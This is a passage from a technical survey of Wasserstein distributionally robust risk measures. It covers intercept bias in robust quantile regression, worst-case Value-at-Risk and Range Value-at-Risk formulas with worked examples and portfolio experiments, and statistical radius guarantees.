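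Scaling X by any k > 0 must scale the risk by k. If ρ(kX) were below kr for some k < 1, the identity would give ρ(X) ≤ ρ(kX) + (1 − k)r < r, a contradiction, because the distance from kX to X is at most (1 − k)r. For k > 1, the same conclusion follows from the convexity of ρ.

Now let s be the best threshold for X. For k < 1,

kr = ρ(kX) ≤ E[ℓ(k(X − s))] ≤ k E[ℓ(X − s)] = kr.

The second inequality holds because ℓ is convex and ℓ(0) = 0. Both inequalities must be equalities, so ℓ is linear between 0 and every value that X − s takes. Larger radii extend these lines without limit, so ℓ has one slope on each side of 0. If s lies at the edge of the range of X, this argument covers only one side of 0, and Zhang and colleagues treat that case separately.

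The theorem concerns identities that are additive in the minimised expected loss, not in its square root, so the variance is not a counterexample. The variance is the smallest value of E[(X − s)²] over all s and has an exact worst-case formula at order 2, but that formula has the root form. The variance itself rises by 2σr + r², where σ is the standard deviation at the reference, so the increase depends on the data.

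At order 1, every convex loss with a bounded slope, such as the Huber loss with a free intercept, has an additive penalty, so the theorem does not extend to that order.

### Intercepts in simulated data

Zhang and colleagues simulated data from a linear model with 30 normally distributed features, true coefficients drawn uniformly between 1 and 5, and normal noise with standard deviation 5. They compared robust quantile regression with a penalised version that used the same norm and penalty strength, and with an unpenalised version. The table gives the intercepts at α = 0.9 for an order-2 ball with Euclidean distance and radius 1/√N, averaged over 100 runs. The true 0.9-quantile of the noise is 6.41.

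| Data points N | Unpenalised | Penalised | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | 2.74 | 5.92 |
| 50 | 3.20 | 4.44 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 5.40 | 7.63 |
| 200 | 6.00 | 6.12 | 7.73 |

With 20 data points and 30 features, the unpenalised model has no unique solution.

At N = 50, the penalised intercept is 1.97 below the noise quantile and the robust one is 0.80 above it. At N = 200, the penalised intercept is much closer to the quantile than the robust one, at 0.28 below compared with 1.32 above. At α = 0.2, where the noise quantile is −4.21, the robust intercept is instead below the quantile and the penalised one above it. With N = 50, the robust intercept is −4.86, the penalised one −3.14 and the unpenalised one −2.78.

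On 10,000 test points, the robust model had a lower check loss than the penalised one at N = 50 and N = 100. The gap narrowed at N = 200, but the robust model still had the lower average loss and smaller losses in its worst runs.

The robust model does better at N = 200 even though its intercept is further from the noise quantile. The noise quantile is the best intercept only if the slopes are exactly right. Errors in the slopes spread out the prediction errors on new data, which raises their 0.9-quantile. For example, suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and the fitted slope vector is off by a Euclidean distance of 3. The standard deviation of the prediction errors is then √(25 + 9) ≈ 5.83, and their 0.9-quantile is 7.47.

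A separate experiment at α = 0.7 used mostly zero coefficients and between 20 and 2,000 data points. When data were scarce, every robust version had a lower test loss than unpenalised quantile regression. The worst-performing robust version used order 1 and measured distance by the largest coordinate change. For small N, it shrank the slopes so much that it did about as well as a model with all slopes set to zero. At the same radius, its penalty is 0.7/0.42 ≈ 1.7 times as strong as the penalty at order infinity.

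### When the robust model has the lower test loss

The two models differ only in their intercepts, so a simple formula gives the difference in their test losses. Take α above 0.5, and let Δ be the amount by which the robust intercept exceeds the penalised one. Call the share of new responses at or below the prediction the coverage. Raising the intercept by a small amount changes the expected check loss at a rate of coverage minus α. The robust model's test loss is therefore lower than the penalised model's by

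the integral, for u from 0 to Δ, of α − (coverage of the penalised model with its intercept raised by u).

The robust model is certain to do at least as well if the penalised model's coverage stays below α as its intercept moves to the robust model's value. It is enough for the average coverage over that move to be below α, so the robust model can cover more than 90% of new cases and still have the lower loss.

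Fitted quantile regressions tend to cover too little. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated unpenalised quantile regression at level 0.9 with 300 data points. With one feature, about 10% of new responses exceeded the prediction, as intended. The rate was visibly above 10% with 15 or 30 features, and more than twice the target with 90. Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 100 data points and 30 features has the same ratio of features to data as the 90-feature case. According to *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the bias exists even when the linear model is correct, and its main source is error in the estimated slopes.

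Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the robust model should perform better at small radii, where the penalised fit is close to the unpenalised one and Δ is small. The argument fails at large radii. With Euclidean distance, ‖β‖∗ is √(1 + ‖b‖₂²), which is at least 1 even if every slope is zero. As the radius grows, the penalised model approaches a constant prediction at the sample quantile, while the robust model's intercept keeps rising by at least 1.33ε (at α = 0.9 and order 2). Eventually nearly every new response lies below the robust model's prediction, and that model's test loss grows in proportion to the radius.

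The theory is little help in choosing a radius. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the worst-case value bounds the true loss for all slopes and intercepts at once with a radius of order 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes only slightly more than two finite moments, but the constant is so large that, at α = 0.9 with 30 features and 10,000 data points, the required radius exceeds 180. In simulations that searched radii up to 2, the smallest radius for which the bound held in at least 95% of runs also shrank roughly like 1/√N.

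All the evidence that the intercept correction helps comes from simulations in which the linear model is correct and the noise is normal. These simulations compare the corrected model with a penalised model that has an unadjusted intercept, although other ways to adjust it exist. Split conformalised quantile regression adds a constant to the predictions and chooses it on held-out data. Gibbs and colleagues choose the constant by leave-one-out cross-validation, which keeps all the data for fitting. They found that a constant alone could not restore coverage when there were many features relative to the number of observations. For a related method that adjusts the quantile level, adding a squared penalty on the slopes solved this problem. Adjusting only the penalty could also restore coverage but tended to shrink the slopes too much.

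In robust training, a single radius conveniently sets both the penalty and the constant. However, the ratio between them comes from the shape of the Wasserstein ball, and the derivation does not relate it to the coverage error in a particular data set. A penalised model with a separately tuned constant would be the natural comparison.

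## Value-at-Risk and other non-convex risk measures, 2022 to 2026

Quantile regression minimises a check loss, and the minimised loss has an exact penalty at every order. But the quantile it estimates, which is VaR when the outputs are losses, has no exact penalty at any finite order. The derivation for spectral measures does not apply to VaR, but the worst-case VaR still has a simple formula.

### Filling the tail

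Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) derived it in *Inf-Convolution, Optimal Allocations, and Model Uncertainty for Tail Risk Measures*, a paper about how several parties should share a loss. Let G₀ be the reference distribution of the output and r = ε‖β‖∗ the radius of the output ball. For every finite order p, the worst-case VaR at level α is the number v that solves

∫ from α to 1 of max(v − G₀⁻¹(u), 0)ᵖ du = rᵖ.

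For VaR to reach v, a share 1 − α of the mass has to lie at or above v. The way to achieve this with the least transport is to take the worst 1 − α of the losses, raise those below v to exactly v and leave the rest alone. The left side measures the transport this requires. The adversary therefore raises the lowest losses in the tail to a common level, as high as the transport budget allows.

For the ten losses of the earlier sections (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10), with level 0.8 and r = 0.5, the worst fifth consists of 6 and 10. At order 2, the worst case raises the 6 to 7.58 and leaves the 10 unchanged, so the worst-case VaR is 7.58. At order 1, raising the 6 to 10 uses 0.4 of the 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 raises both losses to 10.5, which is the worst-case VaR.

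The VaR of these losses is 3, but it rises to 6 if the adversary moves even a tiny amount of mass from 3 to 6. Any positive radius therefore raises the worst-case VaR by at least 3. The upper VaR, the largest v with at least a share 1 − α of the mass at or above it, is already 6 under the reference distribution. Liu, Mao and colleagues proved that the two versions of VaR have the same worst-case value.

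### Why no constant works

Let α be 0.5 and the Wasserstein order be 1, and compare two reference distributions, a uniform distribution on [0, 1] and a point mass at 0.5. Both have a VaR of 0.5.

| Radius r | Worst case, uniform | Increase ÷ r | Worst case, point mass | Increase ÷ r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 0.625 | 16 | 0.516 | 2 |
| 1/32 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.563 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
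| 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

An exact penalty would require the same number in both columns of ratios. At r = 1/8 the two worst cases already differ, at 1 and 0.75. For the uniform reference, the increase is √(2r) up to that radius, which is not proportional to r, so halving the increase requires dividing the radius by four.

With the point mass, the adversary has to raise half of the mass before VaR moves. With the uniform reference, many losses already lie just above the median, and the adversary only has to raise those. If the output has density g near its VaR, then for small r VaR increases by about √(2r/g) at order 1 and ((p + 1)rᵖ/g)^(1/(p+1)) at order p. The increase therefore depends on the output's density near one quantile, which no norm of the weights measures.

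The penalty with the CVaR coefficient (1 − α)^(−1/p) still bounds the worst-case VaR from below and above. Raising the whole tail equally lifts the upper VaR by (1 − α)^(−1/p) r, so the worst-case VaR is at least that much higher. It is at most the worst-case CVaR, since VaR never exceeds CVaR. For the uniform reference with r = 1/8, the bounds are 0.75 and 1, and the worst-case VaR equals the upper bound.

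The formula also applies to chance constraints, which here require the output to stay at or below t with probability at least α under every distribution in the ball. The constraint holds when the transport cost of raising the worst 1 − α share of outputs to t is at least rᵖ. For the ten losses at level 0.8 and t = 12, the order-1 cost is 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so the constraint holds for every r up to 0.8. Exact reformulations of these constraints existed at order 1, and Huang and colleagues extended them to every order. They also asked which non-linear outputs f(z) allow the one-dimensional formula. If the formula holds for VaR at even one level, for every reference distribution and radius, then f must be able to rise at its full slope from every point over every distance, as the norm ‖z‖ can. An exact penalty for the mean of f at orders above 1 requires the same condition.

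### When CVaR can stand in for VaR

A common way to handle a non-convex measure is to replace it with its convex counterpart, the smallest convex measure of the same family that is never below it. For distortion measures, the replacement spreads the weights evenly over stretches of quantiles so that they never decrease towards the worst losses. Both VaR at level α and Range Value-at-Risk (RVaR), which averages the quantiles between α and β and leaves out the most extreme losses, become CVaR at level α.

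In their October 2026 paper on distortion measures, Liu and colleagues showed that, for Wasserstein orders above 1, the replacement keeps the worst-case value only if the reference quantile function is flat on every stretch over which the replacement spreads weight. For VaR at level 0.95, all the losses in the worst 5% would have to be equal, which is rare in data and impossible for a normal distribution.

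A distribution has the same VaR and CVaR only if its tail is flat. For orders above 1, the worst-case distribution for CVaR is unique and shifts the whole tail of the reference distribution up by the same amount, so its tail is flat only if the reference's tail is. At order 1, CVaR has many worst cases, and one of them may have a flat tail even when the reference does not. For example, with the uniform reference at r = 1/8, moving the upper half of the distribution to 1 is a worst case for both measures.

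For the ten losses at level 0.8:

| r | Order 1: VaR | Order 1: CVaR | Order 2: VaR | Order 2: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 8.5 | 6.32 | 8.22 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7.58 | 9.12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12.47 |

At order 1 the two worst cases agree from r = 0.4 upwards, when the filling level reaches the largest loss. At order 2 the gap closes only in the limit. Liu and colleagues proved that the gap never exceeds its value at the reference, which here is 8 − 6 = 2 with the upper VaR. A bound on how much the replacement could overstate the risk can therefore be computed from the data in advance.

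*Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* (2025) considers order-2 balls whose members must also have a given mean and variance. Liu and colleagues point out that the squared distance is then linear in the quantile function. But the constraints also weaken the adversary, who can no longer raise the average loss or its spread. Liu and colleagues recommend them only when the moments are reliable.

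### Range Value-at-Risk and the exact method

RVaR has bounded weights, which give it two penalised upper bounds. The worst-case RVaR is at most the reference value plus r times the L^q norm of the original weights, because Hölder's inequality holds whether or not the weights decrease. It is also at most the worst-case CVaR.

On the ten losses, RVaR between levels 0.5 and 0.8 is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. CVaR at level 0.5 is 4.4. At order 2:

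| r | Bound from RVaR's own weights | Bound from CVaR | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 5.11 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 5.65 | 7.23 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 20.26 | 18.54 | 18.16 |

At r = 0.5 the adversary raises the three losses by 0.91 each. They stay below 6, so their order does not change and the first bound is exact. At r = 2 an equal rise would take the loss of 3 to 6.65, above the loss of 6, and RVaR would exclude it. The adversary does best by raising the losses of 3 and 6 to 6.38 and the other two by 3.77. At r = 10 all five losses in the upper half reach 18.16.

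Liu and colleagues' general method works the same way. At order 2 it adds to each quantile a multiple of its weight, then averages neighbouring quantiles wherever they are out of order. It adjusts the multiple until the Wasserstein distance moved equals the radius. The averaging step is isotonic regression, which a standard algorithm computes quickly. At order 1 the problem is a linear program.

RVaR also has an explicit solution at order 1. The worst-case distribution for VaR at level α fills the tail, and it is a worst case for RVaR from α to any β. For the ten losses with r = 0.5, this distribution raises the losses of 1, 2 and 3 to 3.67, which is the worst-case value of both measures.

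VaR and differences between quantiles put weight on single points, so the averaging method does not apply directly. Liu and colleagues first smooth the measure by spreading each point weight over a range of quantile levels of length η, so VaR at α becomes RVaR from α to α + η. They proved that the worst case of the smoothed measure tends to that of the original measure as η shrinks. For measures with finitely many such points and otherwise bounded weights, the error is at most proportional to η^(1−1/p) when the order p is above 1. At order 2, cutting the error tenfold may therefore require an η a hundred times smaller. The constant in this bound is unknown, so the bound gives no numerical limit on the error at a particular η.

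### An explicit approximation with an error bound

Solving the exact problem repeatedly inside a larger optimisation takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues give an explicit distribution to use instead. They construct it by moving the reference distribution a distance of exactly r towards a target whose tail is flattened and then raised by the worst-case shift for the convex counterpart.

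For VaR at level 0.8 on the ten losses, with order 2 and r = 0.5, flattening the tail replaces the losses 6 and 10 with 8 and 8, and the shift of 1.12 raises both to 9.12. Moving the original losses 49% of the way to 9.12 takes the 6 to 7.52 and the 10 to 9.57.

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Raise the tail equally (the worst case for CVaR) | 7.12 |
| Explicit approximation | 7.52 |
| Exact worst-case VaR | 7.58 |
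| Worst-case CVaR | 9.12 |

The true value must lie between the approximation and the worst-case CVaR, which guarantees that the error is at most 1.60. The actual error is 0.06. For orders above 1, the error guarantee shrinks to zero as the radius grows. If the measure has bounded weights, as RVaR does, the bound from those weights also makes the error guarantee vanish at small radii.

For VaR with a smooth reference distribution, the approximation is poor at small radii. With a uniform reference on [0, 1], α = 0.5, order 2 and r = 0.01, the worst-case VaR is 0.067 above the reference value, but the approximation gives an increase of only 0.026. The approximate increase is proportional to r, whereas the true increase is proportional to r^(2/3).

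Liu and colleagues tested the method against a tolerance of 5% of the standard deviation of the loss. One test used the weights Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992 to describe how people treat risk, which overweight the best and worst outcomes. With a normal reference, the bounds guaranteed the tolerance only up to a radius of 0.066 standard deviations, and the largest error on the test grid was 0.151. For RVaR between 0.95 and 0.975 with a uniform reference, an even simpler approximation, the equal shift of the tail, was guaranteed to meet the tolerance at every radius.

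### What the replacement does to a portfolio

If the reference distribution is normal, all portfolios share one worst-case curve. Let s be the standard deviation of a portfolio's loss and S(δ) the worst-case value of the measure over a ball of radius δ around the standard normal. The worst-case value for the portfolio is

mean loss + s × S(ε‖β‖∗/s).

For a convex risk measure, S is a straight line, and the formula becomes the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation s plus a multiple of ε‖β‖∗. The last two terms are no longer separate when the measure is non-convex, because S is then curved.

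Liu and colleagues compared three ways to choose a portfolio of three assets with mean losses of 8%, 7.5% and 7%, standard deviations of 12%, 20% and 32%, and correlations of 0.3. They used Tversky and Kahneman's weights and an order-2 Wasserstein ball, and searched 20,301 portfolios without short positions. The radius is given as a fraction of the square root of the sum of the three variances. The last column gives the exact worst-case value for each chosen portfolio.

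| Radius | Objective minimised | Weights (%) | Exact worst-case value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Exact | 40.5 / 35 / 24.5 | 12.380 |
| 10% | Explicit approximation | 38.5 / 35.5 / 26 | 12.382 |
| 10% | Convex counterpart | 52.5 / 33 / 14.5 | 12.510 |
| 20% | Exact | 37.5 / 34.5 / 28 | 15.237 |
| 20% | Explicit approximation | 32 / 34 / 34 | 15.296 |
| 20% | Convex counterpart | 45 / 34.5 / 20.5 | 15.350 |

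The convex counterpart drops the extra weight on good outcomes, so it favours the asset that varies least. The portfolio weights change by up to 12 percentage points, but the exact worst-case value rises by only about 1%. The experiment measures regret under the model and uses no market returns, so it gives no evidence on which portfolio would do better in practice.

A second experiment minimised the gap between the 75% and 25% quantiles of the loss, a measure of spread that is neither monotone nor convex. The exact minimum can be computed independently, since for a normal reference the adversary allocates half of the squared budget to each tail. At the smaller of two radii, the smoothed method gave a minimum of 0.2011 with η = 0.1 and 0.1834 with η = 0.05. With η = 0.01 it matched the independently computed value of 0.177117 to all six decimals and chose the same portfolio.

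### A guarantee for one fixed model

The statistical guarantee that Wu and colleagues proved for linear models does not depend on a penalty form. It holds for any ρ that depends only on the distribution of the output, so it covers VaR. Fix the weights β before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − η, the true risk is at most the worst-case value over the ball around the N data points, if the radius is

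ε = (1/L) √(log(c₁/η)/(c₂N))

and N is large enough. Here L is the smallest dual norm among the permitted weights, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the order, the largest permitted norm and the tails of the data.

The proof first uses a concentration inequality by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin to bound the distance between the one-dimensional empirical and true output distributions. By the projection identity, the output ball has radius ε‖β‖∗, which is at least εL, so it contains the true output distribution. The worst-case risk is the maximum over this ball, so it is at least the true risk for any ρ.

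The conditions on the weights are mild. In regression and portfolio choice, the user only has to bound the weights. They already stay away from zero, because the response always has weight 1 and portfolio weights add up to 1. The condition on the data is stronger. The average of exp(‖X‖ᵃ), where X is the vector of inputs, must be finite for some a greater than p. Normally distributed data satisfy this for p = 1 but not for p = 2. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula for ε, but it can affect ε through c₁ and c₂, since ‖X‖ usually grows with the number of inputs.

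The 2022 preprint states the 1/√N rate for every order, but in general it holds only at order 1. Fournier and Guillin's inequality bounds the p-th power of the distance, and the preprint applies it to the distance itself. For example, suppose the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its upper VaR at level 0.5 is 1. A sample of 10,000 might contain 5,050 zeros, one standard deviation more than expected, and its upper VaR is then 0. To bring it back to 1, the adversary has to move 0.5% of the mass by one unit, which takes a radius of 0.005 at order 1 and √0.005 ≈ 0.071 at order 2. With 100 times as much data, the same one-standard-deviation error requires radii of 0.0005 and 0.022. The required radius therefore shrinks like N^(−1/4) at order 2 and like N^(−1/(2p)) at order p.

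This problem does not arise for a measure with an exact penalty and bounded weights, such as CVaR. The sample CVaR differs from the true CVaR by at most the order-1 Wasserstein distance divided by 1 − α, and the penalty adds (1 − α)^(−1/p) ε‖β‖∗. A radius of order 1/√N is therefore enough for CVaR at every Wasserstein order p.

### A guarantee for every model at once

The preprint applies its bound to the trained weights, but the bound holds only for a β fixed before training. If each of 100 candidate models has an independent 5% chance of violating its bound, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%, and training tends to pick a model whose risk the sample understates.

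For a finite number K of candidates, dividing η by K makes the bound hold for all of them at once, and the radius grows only like √(log K). For infinitely many, Wu and colleagues cover the set of weights with a grid so fine that every β is within 1/N of a grid point. In n dimensions, the logarithm of the number of grid points is at most about n log(1 + 2BN), where B is the diameter of the set. The radius at order 1 then grows to the order of √(n log N/N), so it depends on the dimension again. With 30 weights, 10,000 data points, B = 2, η = 0.05 and c₁ = 1, the radius is about ten times the one for a single model.

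To extend the argument from the grid points to all other weights, Wu and colleagues need their condition that ρ changes by at most a constant times the L^k distance between outputs. VaR violates this condition for every finite k, because moving a small probability mass across a gap barely changes the output on average but can change VaR by the gap's full width. For expected losses such as the mean square, they use a weaker condition that still limits how fast the loss changes with the weights.

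Comparing the output distributions directly avoids a condition on ρ. If two weight vectors are within 1/N of each other, their output distributions are within C/N, both in the sample and in the population, where C is the p-th-power average size of the data. Enlarging the radius by a term of order 1/N therefore makes the output ball contain the true output distribution for all permitted weights at once. The guarantee then covers every trained model and every ρ that depends only on the output distribution, including VaR.

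This argument places the true distribution in a max-sliced Wasserstein ball. In high dimensions, this ball can contain the true distribution at a radius far too small for the ordinary Wasserstein ball to contain it. Wu and colleagues showed that the two balls give the same worst-case value for linear models, so the ordinary worst-case value bounds the true risk even when the true distribution lies outside the ordinary ball.
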